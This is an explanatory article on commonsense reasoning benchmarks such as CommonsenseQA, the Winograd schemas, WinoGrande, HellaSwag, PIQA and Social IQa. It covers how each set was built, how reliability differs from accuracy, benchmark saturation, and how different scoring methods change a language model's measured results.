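# Commonsense reasoning benchmarks and their use for measuring the reliability of language models

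## What commonsense benchmarks are and what reliability means

Commonsense reasoning benchmarks are sets of questions about everyday life that researchers use to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most adults find the questions easy. Well-known benchmarks include the Winograd schemas, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, all created between 2010 and 2020. Researchers built them to measure how often a model picks the right answer. They now also use them to judge whether people can depend on a model, which requires more than counting right answers.

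### A question and its score

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 multiple-choice questions. One is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?", and a model has to choose from five options: waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom. The option counted as correct, here "bridge", is called the gold answer, and the four wrong options are called distractors. "Waterfall" is the most tempting distractor because the question includes the words "water falling", but someone who stands in a waterfall gets wet. The question doesn't state that fact, or that a bridge holds people above the water, so the reader has to supply both.

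Accuracy is the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the gold answer. It means little without the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, HellaSwag four, Social IQa three and PIQA two. Chance is therefore 20% on CommonsenseQA and 50% on PIQA, so a score of 60% is far above chance on the first and only a little above it on the second. Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, so a score of 90% corresponds to *k* = 87.5% with five options and *k* = 80% with two. Real models can often rule out an option or two, so the formula gives only a rough correction.

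A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark depends on the wrong answers, called distractors, as much as on the number of options. BERT-large, a Google language model from 2018, scored 55.9% on CommonsenseQA after training on part of it, the best result of any model that Talmor and colleagues tried. When they replaced the hard distractors with random words and phrases, the same kind of model scored 92.3%.

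For comparison with people, Talmor and colleagues had five crowd workers answer each of 100 of the questions. The majority answer matched the gold answer 88.9% of the time.

### What researchers mean by common sense

In this field, common sense means a broad body of background knowledge rather than a single skill. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) describes it as everyday knowledge of physical objects, events, social relations, beliefs, goals, emotions, norms and likely consequences. Talmor and colleagues give the example of a listener who is told that Simon heard a lawn mower and infers at once that the mower was near him, and probably outdoors at street level. They examined 100 of their own questions and found that 41% required knowledge of where things are, 23% of cause and effect, and 15% of social conventions. Many questions required more than one kind.

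Each benchmark covers a different kind of common sense. HellaSwag covers how everyday scenes plausibly continue, Social IQa covers people's motives and reactions, and PIQA covers what one can do with physical objects. The Winograd schemas and a larger successor, WinoGrande, are puzzles about what a pronoun or a blank in a sentence refers to.

People rarely write down commonsense knowledge because it is too obvious to mention. Linguists call this reporting bias, and it was one reason to expect that systems that learn from text would struggle with common sense. But BERT-large's score of 55.9%, though far below the human figure, was nearly three times the chance level, so text evidently conveys a good deal of common sense indirectly.

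### Capability and reliability

A model's capability is the most advanced tasks it can perform, and its reliability is the most advanced tasks it can perform consistently without error, which are usually much easier. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) calls these the model's "capabilities frontier" and "reliability frontier".

A model's capability and its reliability can differ widely. By early 2025, developers were testing models on questions for doctoral students. Vendrow and colleagues gave the leading models of the time a Winograd schema in which someone cannot find a spoon and stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, took "it" to be the pen rather than the coffee.

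Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable on a kind of task if it always or nearly always answers unambiguous, clearly defined questions of that kind correctly. The questions must be unambiguous because a miss on a question with two defensible answers is not evidence against the model. Failing at a hard task such as graduate physics shows that a model lacks a capability, but a model that solves graduate physics and sometimes gets easy commonsense questions wrong has a reliability problem.

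Reliability has three parts. The first is near-perfect accuracy on clear questions. The second is consistency, which means giving the same answer to equivalent versions of a question, whether or not the answer is right. The third is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

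Engineers in older fields have arrived at a similar list. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry in order to assess AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They settled on four dimensions:

- consistency, or the same behaviour on repeated runs
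- robustness, or stable performance when the wording or the conditions change
- predictability, which includes calibration
- safety, or limited harm when something does go wrong

Fewer aspects of reliability apply to multiple-choice questions. Consistency covers both repeated runs and reworded questions, and safety is left out because choosing a wrong answer in a quiz does no harm.

### Two models that both score 90%

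Two models can each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly on every run, with one missing the same ten questions each time and the other missing a different ten. A benchmark that reports accuracy from a single run gives them the same score.

A and B differ a great deal in use. Once someone has found A's ten bad questions, they can avoid giving it that kind of question and trust it on the others. Rabanser and colleagues make this point about agents, noting that failures allow targeted repairs and guardrails only when they occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. B could miss any question. If its misses fall at random, then after ten runs it will have answered only about 35 of the 100 questions correctly every time. However, asking B several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of its errors, while A would repeat its mistakes.

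The two models can also differ in how accurate their confidence is. Suppose both report 90% confidence in every answer. Both are perfectly calibrated on average, but only B's confidence is correct for each question, because A is certain to be right on 90 questions and wrong on the other ten. If A instead reported low confidence on those ten, it would have the same accuracy but be far more useful, because a person could check those answers.

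Real models show the same gap between accuracy and consistency. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 trick questions about everyday situations several times each, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, gave correct answers 80.3% of the time but was right on every run for only 74.0% of the questions. The two measures can also rank models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4, 74.3% to 70.7%, but answered fewer questions correctly on every run, 58.0% to 63.0%. Tang describes ten runs per question but counts 300 responses per model, which implies three runs, and the published percentages are consistent with three. More runs could lower the share of questions answered correctly every time but not raise it. Tang also chose the questions to trip models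 up, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary ones.

Rewording has a similar effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures both the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, its best-case performance, and the share that it gets right in every wording. Accuracy on the original wording fell between the two. The layout of the prompt can matter even more. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which covers ten smaller models and five versions of each prompt, moving the task instruction within the prompt changed accuracy on classification tasks by tens of points.

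Better models are probably more reliable on the whole, but an accuracy of 90% or 95% isn't enough to determine how reliable a particular model is. Rabanser and colleagues note that a model with 100% accuracy is bound to be consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by claiming certainty every time. Below 100%, the evidence is mixed. Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer mistakes on simple questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the gap between best-case and every-wording accuracy shrank for stronger models but remained visible even at high accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had improved a lot. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The tasks in that study were long, with many steps at which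 two runs could diverge, so reliability may lag less on questions with five answer options.

### The usual life of a benchmark

Vendrow and colleagues describe a course that most benchmarks follow. Researchers publish a benchmark when the best models score below 50% on it. Scores climb and then flatten, often at around 90 to 95%. Researchers then declare the benchmark "saturated", attribute the remaining errors to label noise (mistakes and arbitrary choices in the gold answers), and move on to a harder benchmark.

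The top score on CommonsenseQA rose from BERT-large's 55.9% in 2018 to 89.4% in 2021, when *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reported that a Microsoft system had passed the human score of 88.9% for the first time. The human score comes from 100 questions, so the half-point margin is less than one question. The system also looked up facts in ConceptNet, the database of everyday concepts from which the question writers had drawn their material. Access to ConceptNet helps on this benchmark but might help much less elsewhere.

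*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines "saturated" more exactly. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has reached. The paper's saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, roughly the size of difference that luck in the choice of questions could produce. The index equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2% and the standard error was about 3.4 points, so *R* was 0.3 and the index was 0.92.

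Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, which include CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the index. They deliberately treat each test as smaller than it is, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. This makes the standard error ten times larger and saturation easier to reach. When they used the full sizes instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category.

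When a benchmark saturates, with top models converging near its ceiling, the models may simply have mastered the task, provided the benchmark is a valid test of it, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. The models may still differ in robustness and calibration in ways that accuracy scores are too coarse to show.

According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks that would once have guided research for years now become obsolete in months, and a new one is of no use if the top model already scores 80% on it. The paper recommends a starting accuracy between 0.1% and 10%. That makes sense for tracking capability, but the useful questions for measuring reliability are the ones that models already get right most of the time.

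This is why the last errors matter. Suppose a model scores 95%, and three of its five errors per hundred questions come from a faulty answer key. It still fails two clear questions in every hundred. A service that sent it a thousand such questions a day would give about twenty wrong answers, on matters so simple that users might not think to check. Anyone who retires the benchmark at 95% won't learn whether the model's true failure rate on clear questions is 2% or zero, and Vendrow and colleagues argue that developers then have no incentive to fix the remaining errors.

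People who blame faulty labels for models' errors are partly right. Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks by hand and found that, on most of them, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the models' errors. The share was about a tenth on the Winograd schemas, the only commonsense benchmark among the fifteen. On a cleaned "platinum" set of 195 Winograd questions, the best of the 24 models they tested still missed three, and the worst missed 39.

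## Choosing a benchmark: how the questions were written and what they test

Benchmarks that measure reliability with everyday questions differ in topic and in how their wrong answers were produced. These answers are the hard part of making a benchmark, because a person should reject them at once but a program that only matches words should be likely to choose them. The method used to produce them affects what a model's mistakes mean.

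### How crowd workers built CommonsenseQA

Talmor and colleagues started from ConceptNet, which stores everyday knowledge as pairs of concepts joined by a relation, such as "gambler", "capable of" and "lose money". They dropped vague relations like "related to", along with long phrases and near-identical pairs, and kept 236,208 entries out of 32 million. They then made the questions in four steps:

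1. They grouped entries that had the same source concept and the same relation but different target concepts. One group linked "river", by the relation "at location", to waterfall, bridge and valley.
2. A crowd worker wrote three questions that mentioned the source concept, one for each target. Each question had to fit its own target and exclude the other two.
3. The worker added two more distractors to each question, one picked from ConceptNet and one invented.
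4. Two other workers checked each question, either by choosing an answer or by marking it unanswerable.

All three targets are found at rivers, so the word "river" doesn't help to choose among them, and the worker has to supply a fact that does. For "waterfall", the worker asked where on a river a person can catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. For "bridge", the worker asked where a person can watch water fall without getting wet. The "valley" question describes someone crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body. It can be answered only by elimination, because a person on a bridge would have dry feet and a person under a waterfall would be soaked.

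Workers wrote 16,242 questions, of which 12,247 went into the benchmark. The check in the fourth step was lenient. A question passed if at least one of its two checkers picked the gold answer, so questions that divided the checkers stayed in. Two people guessing at random among five options would let a question through 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). This leniency matters to anyone who wants to count failures on clear questions.

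Of the questions, 47.3% came from the "at location" relation and 17.3% from "causes". The writers didn't see the relation and often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from a location entry but tests a social convention. Ten workers wrote more than 85% of the questions.

BERT-large's accuracy was 55.9% overall but varied widely with the kind of question. In a sample of 100 questions, it answered 77.7% correctly where the wording hinted at the answer, such as one where a car leaves a freeway by an "exit ramp". It answered 23.8% correctly where the answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met one of them. In one such question, about where a traveller can store a book, the answer is "suitcase" and a distractor is "library of congress".

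Talmor and colleagues divided the questions at random into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They also tried a division in which no source concept appeared in more than one part. BERT-large did better on this second division, at 63.6%, although researchers usually expect unfamiliar concepts to be harder. Talmor and colleagues suggest that a model trained on one "river" question learns to link rivers with its answer, which misleads it on another "river" question with a different answer. Scores from the two divisions are therefore not comparable.

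### Winograd schemas and their twins

There are far fewer Winograd schemas, and the idea behind them is much older. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces them to a sentence in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of pairs of sentences like these as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

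A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences, called twins, that differ in one or two words. Each contains two possible referents and a pronoun, and the changed word switches which referent is right. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", with "small" in the other twin. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve without understanding the situation:

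- Grammar and basic word meaning must not settle the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, since pills can't be pregnant.
- Word association must not settle it either. A racing car that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.
- Both twins must sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader doesn't notice the ambiguity.

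The twin sentences protect against shortcuts because any clue outside the changed word points to the same referent in both, and so is wrong in one of them. For instance, a program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun gets exactly half of the sentences right. None of the other benchmarks has as strong a guarantee against such shortcuts.

Good twin sentences are hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at a steady three schemas an hour. The standard set has 285 sentences, but many researchers report results on only the first 273. Even the experts who wrote them missed some word associations that give away the answer. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%, solvable from simple word patterns. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired,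 and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

### What the defeat of the Winograd challenge showed

For most of a decade, the schemas seemed too hard for computers. At the only formal contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems, which were taken from published texts rather than written in matched pairs. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on a version of the schemas than a program that always gave the most common answer. In May 2019, Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and by November a team at the Allen Institute for AI had reached 90.1%.

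These systems were language models trained first on a large amount of ordinary text and then on pronoun puzzles, and training on more puzzles improved their scores. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, scored 83.1% on the Winograd set after training on 1,886 puzzles from an earlier collection, and 90.1% after training on the paper's own collection of about 40,000.

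The defeat showed that a program can resolve these pronouns nearly as well as people do without anyone writing down facts about suitcases or city councils. It also refuted the designers' assumption that a machine would need common sense to solve the schemas because people use it to do so. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom helped design the test, now call that assumption a mistake.

The defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge did not show that the systems had common sense in general. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the schemas hardly touch on ethics, practical crafts or what one person thinks another believes. Systems that picked the right referent often couldn't pick the right explanation for it. Kocijan and colleagues also cite researchers who attributed part of the progress to lenient scoring, leftover word clues and knowledge that leaked in from the training text. When those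 researchers corrected for these problems, their models' scores fell sharply, although they tested only models trained specifically on such puzzles. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned that "very smart engineering types" would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem.

That verdict concerns systems from 2019 to 2022, and today's models are far more capable. But the same caution still applies to every benchmark in this section, because success on one narrow form of question is by itself weak evidence of ability outside it. Failure is safer evidence about reliability, since a model that misses a clear Winograd sentence has certainly failed at something easy.

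### WinoGrande: more twins, then a filter

Because the Winograd set was small, Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write thousands of twin questions. Each worker had to use a word from a random article on WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, which kept the topics varied. Three other workers checked each question, and 53,000 of the 77,000 passed. In one question, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". Its twin has "more" instead of "less". The published version replaces the pronoun with a blank, which the model fills with one of the two names.

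Sakaguchi and colleagues then ran a filter called AFLite to remove questions that a program could answer from a pattern in the dataset. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and used the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers that represents its wording. The filter itself repeats these steps:

1. Train 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the answer from the numbers alone.
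2. For each question, work out how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
3. Delete up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers got right most often, provided the rate is at least 75%.
4. Stop when a round finds fewer than 500 to delete.

The filter left 12,282 questions. In one deleted pair, a monkey played with balls and ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. "Exciting" refers to the balls he liked and "dull" to the blocks he ignored, so a program can answer both by matching positive words with positive words and negative with negative, without knowing anything about monkeys. This pattern shows up only across thousands of questions.

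RoBERTa reached 79.1% on the filtered test questions after training on the full set, compared with 94.0% for people. When given only the words next to the blank, it scored 50.0%, which is chance, so most of the questions require the whole sentence.

The filter often deleted one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of remaining questions without a twin at about a third, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Those questions lack the guarantee that comes with twins. Kocijan and colleagues also found careless items, such as one about a waiter who can't cover round tables with square tablecloths "because the tables/tablecloths were square".

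### HellaSwag: wrong answers written by a machine

SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, gave a caption from a video and asked which caption came next. People scored 88%, and BERT soon scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of the machine-written wrong endings, and they built HellaSwag as a replacement with better wrong endings.

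"HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" took video captions and passages from WikiHow and used the real continuation as the correct answer. An early GPT model wrote many false endings, which were then selected by a procedure called adversarial filtering. In each round, BERT-large trained on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, and the procedure replaced the fakes that BERT easily spotted in the rest of the data with other generated endings. The rounds continued until BERT's accuracy stopped falling. Crowd workers then read the remaining fakes and rejected any that sounded realistic.

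In one question, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The correct ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In a question about driving, one wrong ending advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds. The wrong endings use words that fit the topic but are wrong in meaning, so the test isolates the ability to judge whether a sequence of events makes sense.

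Both people and BERT had trouble spotting short fake endings and easily spotted very long ones. Two-sentence endings after up to three sentences of context worked best. People at first scored only 60% on the caption questions, which have short endings, and several rounds of human checking raised that to 94%. The final set has 70,000 questions, of which 45,000 come from WikiHow. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT-large scored 47.3%, while random guessing would score 25%. Later checks found many flawed questions that this process had missed.

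Using a model to filter a benchmark's questions can lower that model's score on the benchmark. PIQA's filter used BERT, which then scored lower on PIQA than an older GPT model that it usually beat. On HellaSwag, BERT-large still scored highest of the models tested, even though the filter had used it to select the wrong endings. Anyone comparing two models on a filtered benchmark should check whether either is closely related to the model used in the filter.

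### PIQA and Social IQa: objects and people

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) gives each question as a goal with two possible solutions. For example, the choices for making an outdoor pillow are to blow into either a trash bag or a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. Bisk and colleagues first asked workers to think up tasks freely, but the answers were full of forks, knives and hammers, so they showed each worker a page from Instructables, a website of home projects, as inspiration. The worker then wrote a goal, a solution that works and a "trick" that sounds right but fails.

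About 60% of PIQA's solution pairs differ by only one or two words, which gives the benchmark some of the precision of the Winograd twins. If two solutions differ only in "tin can" and "trash bag", a mistake must involve cans and bags. People scored 94.9% and RoBERTa 77.1%. Bisk and colleagues noted that people had rejected a few gold answers that were correct, but that confirming them took a web search.

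*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) bases its questions about people on ATOMIC, a database of about 24,000 short events with their causes and effects. Workers turned an event into a small story, then wrote a question about it with correct answers. In one story, Alex has just made food and spills it all over the floor. Asked what Alex will want to do next, the model should choose "mop up" over "taste the food" and "run around in the mess".

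Sap and colleagues wanted wrong answers that read like right ones, so they collected some by asking other workers a different question and using their correct answers. For example, they asked what Alex needed to do before the spill. "Get ready to eat" is a good answer to that question but a bad answer to what she will do next. This method tests whether a model keeps track of time and cause. BERT-large, which scored 64.5%, often failed by choosing things that had already happened or feelings that belonged to the other person in the story.

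People scored only 84.4% on Social IQa, the lowest human figure among the benchmarks here. Feelings are harder to pin down than pillows.

### CommonsenseQA 2.0: players against a model

The filters described so far delete easy questions after someone has written them. For *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (2022), Talmor, Yoran and colleagues instead turned question writing into a game, to get harder questions from the start. Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale for *CODAH* (2019). They gave university students extra credit for questions that BERT got wrong, and collected 2,801 questions.

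In the game, a player sees a topic, such as "playing card", and a phrase, such as "is capable of", and writes a yes/no question or a statement. One player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese", which is true. A model answers immediately. The player earns 3 points if the model is right. If it is wrong, the player earns 5 points, plus 4 for using the topic and 4 for using the phrase. Other players also judge the statement. The writer loses 3 points if the checking process discards it and 2 points if the final answer differs from the writer's. Without these penalties, a player could claim that the model was wrong every time.

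Talmor, Yoran and colleagues retrained the model five times as questions came in, so that a trick stopped working once many players had used it. The questions got harder as a result. On newly written questions, the accuracy of stronger models not used in the game fell from 74% to 66% over the period.

CommonsenseQA 2.0 contains 14,343 questions, selected from 144,682. People scored 94.1% on them, while the best model, the 11-billion-parameter UNICORN, scored 70.2%. GPT-3, a far larger model that was given five worked examples instead of being fine-tuned, scored 52.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

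In a smaller reliability experiment in the same paper, the researchers wrote several close variants of each of 60 questions. For example, they wrote "A bird has wings" and "A bird has only one wing" as variants of "A bird has 3 wings". UNICORN answered 68.8% of all the questions correctly, but it got a question and all its variants right in only 18.3% of the groups.

### Comparing the benchmarks

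| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Who wrote it | Human accuracy | Best early model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | 5 | Crowd workers, from ConceptNet | 88.9% (majority of 5) | 55.9% |
| Winograd schemas | 273 or 285 | 2 | Experts, mostly Ernest Davis | 86.5% to 96.5%, depending on the study | Little above 50% |
| WinoGrande | 43,972, of which 12,282 filtered | 2 | Crowd workers | 94.0% (majority of 3) | 79.1% |
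| HellaSwag | 70,000 | 4 | Captions and WikiHow, with wrong endings by a GPT model | 95.6% (majority of 5) | 47.3% |
| PIQA | About 21,000 | 2 | Crowd workers, inspired by Instructables | 94.9% (majority of pre-tested workers) | 77.1% |
| Social IQa | 37,588 | 3 | Crowd workers, from ATOMIC | 84.4% (3 workers per question) | 64.5% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 14,343 | 2 (yes/no) | Paid players | 94.1% (majority) | 70.2% |

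The human scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different procedures. For CommonsenseQA, the workers took no qualifying test, and the score covers only 100 questions, so chance in which questions were chosen could shift it by about six points either way. PIQA used only people who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task. For Social IQa, three workers answered each of 900 test questions. On the Winograd schemas, one study measured 92.1%, another 96.5%, and a third, which didn't describe its method, 86.5%.

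Majority voting also raises measured human accuracy. In CommonsenseQA 2.0, a single person agreed with the final answer 90.3% of the time, and the majority 94.1%. Where the individual figure has been published, it is a fairer comparison for a single model answer than the pooled answer of five people. If people's mistakes were independent, a vote of three would raise 90.3% to about 97%. The smaller gain suggests that people get the same questions wrong, perhaps because those questions are unclear or have the wrong gold answer.

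### How many of the questions need common sense

A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. Two questions in CommonsenseQA 2.0 ask whether a male seahorse can give birth and whether electrons are smaller than mesons. Most people who know the answers learned them from a book or a documentary.

In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to count such questions. They contrasted commonsense knowledge with what they call referenced knowledge, which covers encyclopedic facts, definitions, laws and expertise. The two features that best separated them were that people usually acquire commonsense knowledge from their own experience rather than from school or the media, and that it rests on shared belief rather than on proof or a written rule. For example, it is commonsense knowledge that mountains are high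 and that people are sad at funerals, while the height of Mount Fuji and whether California allows pistols are referenced knowledge.

Three postgraduate researchers in the field classified 100 questions from each benchmark by majority vote. They judged that 27% of CommonsenseQA questions (plus or minus 9 points) and 56% of CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions (plus or minus 10) needed referenced knowledge instead of common sense. Do and colleagues later classified 300 questions from each. Their published percentages fit 67 such questions for CommonsenseQA (22%) and 190 for CommonsenseQA 2.0 (63%), both within the original margins.

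In samples of 50 questions each from other benchmarks, almost all the Winograd schemas tested common sense, but about half of HellaSwag's WikiHow questions did not. Since WikiHow supplies 45,000 of HellaSwag's 70,000 questions, roughly a third of that benchmark may test specialised know-how.

These shares depend on a disputable line between commonsense and referenced knowledge. Under the definition, the fact that the sun gives heat and light counts as referenced knowledge because science has established it, though children also know it from experience. Davis has called the boundaries between the kinds of knowledge "extremely vague" and any attempt to make them precise a wasted effort. Do and colleagues also report that models did worse on the commonsense questions, by 4 to 7 points in most cases. The CommonsenseQA sample had only 67 referenced questions, so a gap of that size could easily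 be due to chance. ChatGPT showed almost no gap on that sample and did better on the commonsense questions in CommonsenseQA 2.0.

The distinction matters less for measuring reliability than for making claims about reasoning. A factual question that nearly everyone can answer is a fair test of whether a model gets easy things wrong. The seahorse question is a poor test because many adults would also get it wrong. Anyone claiming that a model's *common sense* is reliable should sort the questions first or use the Winograd schemas.

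### Which design suits which question

An evaluator measuring how often a model fails on clear questions needs questions on which people agree. PIQA and the Winograd schemas, preferably in a cleaned version, suit this better than Social IQa, where nearly one human answer in six differs from the answer marked correct. A small benchmark also cannot show that failures are very rare. A model that answers all 195 questions of the cleaned Winograd set correctly could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. To show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, a model must answer about 3,000 clear questions without a mistake, and only the larger benchmarks have that many.

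Minimal pairs test whether a model's answers change when they should. The Winograd twins are the best source, followed by the PIQA questions whose solutions differ by a word or two. WinoGrande's filtered questions are a weaker choice because filtering removed many questions' partners. Its unfiltered training questions still come in pairs, but models may have been trained on them.

CommonsenseQA is convenient for the opposite test, which checks whether answers stay the same when only the wording changes. Its questions average 13 words and its answers one or two, so an evaluator can reword a question or shuffle the options without much risk of changing the meaning. With five options, a model that guesses is also less likely to repeat an answer by luck than it would be with two. HellaSwag is harder to use for this test because a small change to a three-sentence passage can make a different ending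 fit.

Questions with more options also make it easier to test whether a model is more confident when it is correct. A model's confidence in its chosen answer can't sensibly fall below 50% on a two-option question, but it can range from 20% to 100% on a five-option question. Social IQa's ambiguity is useful for checking whether a model is less confident when people disagree about the answer.

Adversarial sets such as CommonsenseQA 2.0 and HellaSwag contain questions chosen because some model got them wrong. They are useful for finding weak spots to examine further, but a model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often it will fail on ordinary users' questions. The subject matter should also match the intended use. Social IQa is closer to the work of an assistant that deals with people, and PIQA is closer to that of one that gives household advice.

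All of these questions have been public for years. An evaluator who suspects that a model has already seen them can write new ones. At Davis's pace of three schemas an hour, one skilled person could write 100 new schemas in about 33 hours.

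## Running the test and reading the score

After choosing a benchmark, an evaluator puts its questions to a model and marks the output right or wrong. There are three common ways to do this, and they can give the same model very different scores on the same questions.

### Three ways to get an answer

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead and call the sum the log-likelihood. This number is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

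In log-likelihood scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The evaluator adds each option in turn after the question and counts the one whose text has the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, traces the method to OpenAI's 2020 evaluation of GPT-3.

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and the evaluator checks which letter the model gives the highest probability as the next token. This takes less compute because the model reads one prompt instead of one per option. Some models favour certain letters whatever the options contain, but removing the letters isn't a good fix. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that doing so usually lowered accuracy on three benchmarks, including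 CommonsenseQA.

In free generation, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer from it. Evaluators must use this method when a company's service returns text without probabilities. *Global PIQA* (2025), a version of PIQA in more than 100 languages, recommends free generation for most uses and log-likelihood scoring for base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions.

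### One question, two answers

The first two methods can disagree, for example on the CommonsenseQA question about seeing water falling without getting wet. The gold answer is "bridge". The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the disagreement.

| Option | Probability of the text after the question | Probability of the text after "Answer:" alone | First divided by second | Probability of the letter |
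|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. waterfall | 0.080 | 0.0004 | 200 | 0.24 |
| B. bridge | 0.050 | 0.0001 | 500 | 0.55 |
| C. valley | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.04 |
| D. stream | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.05 |
| E. bottom | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.08 |

With log-likelihood scoring, the model's answer is "waterfall", because ln 0.080 (−2.5) is higher than ln 0.050 (−3.0). With letter scoring, the same model's answer is B, the gold answer.

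*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that log-likelihood scoring goes wrong here because it mixes how likely an option is to be the answer with how likely its wording is as ordinary text. The phrase "water falling" makes the word "waterfall" likely whether or not it answers the question. The model also never sees the list of options, so it may put much of its probability on good answers that aren't on the list, such as "on a footbridge".

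One correction divides the probability of each option by its probability when the prompt contains only the word "Answer:". This measures how much the question raises the probability of the option. In the table, the question raises the probability of "bridge" 500-fold and that of "waterfall" only 200-fold, so the corrected method picks "bridge". Researchers call this normalisation by pointwise mutual information, or PMI.

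### How the length of an option affects its score

When options differ in length, the total log-likelihood favours short ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose one ending has three tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and another has eight with a probability of 0.4 each. The totals are 3 × ln 0.2 = −4.8 and 8 × ln 0.4 = −7.3, so the short ending scores higher, although the model gives each token of the long one a higher probability.

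*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to adjust for length. The first divides the total by the number of tokens. In the example, this gives −1.6 for the short ending and −0.9 for the long one, so the long one scores higher. The second divides by the number of bytes, which for plain English text is the number of characters. Models split text into tokens differently, but the byte count is the same for all of them.

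Dividing by length can overcorrect and favor longer endings. The first words of a text are hard to predict and later ones are easier, so the average log-probability per token tends to rise as a text gets longer. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions. In half of those questions, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.72 when the right ending was the longest of the four and 0.59 when it wasn't. Its overall score was 0.62, because the right ending is the longest in only about 23% of the questions. Some of the gap may arise because questions with long right endings are easier in other ways.

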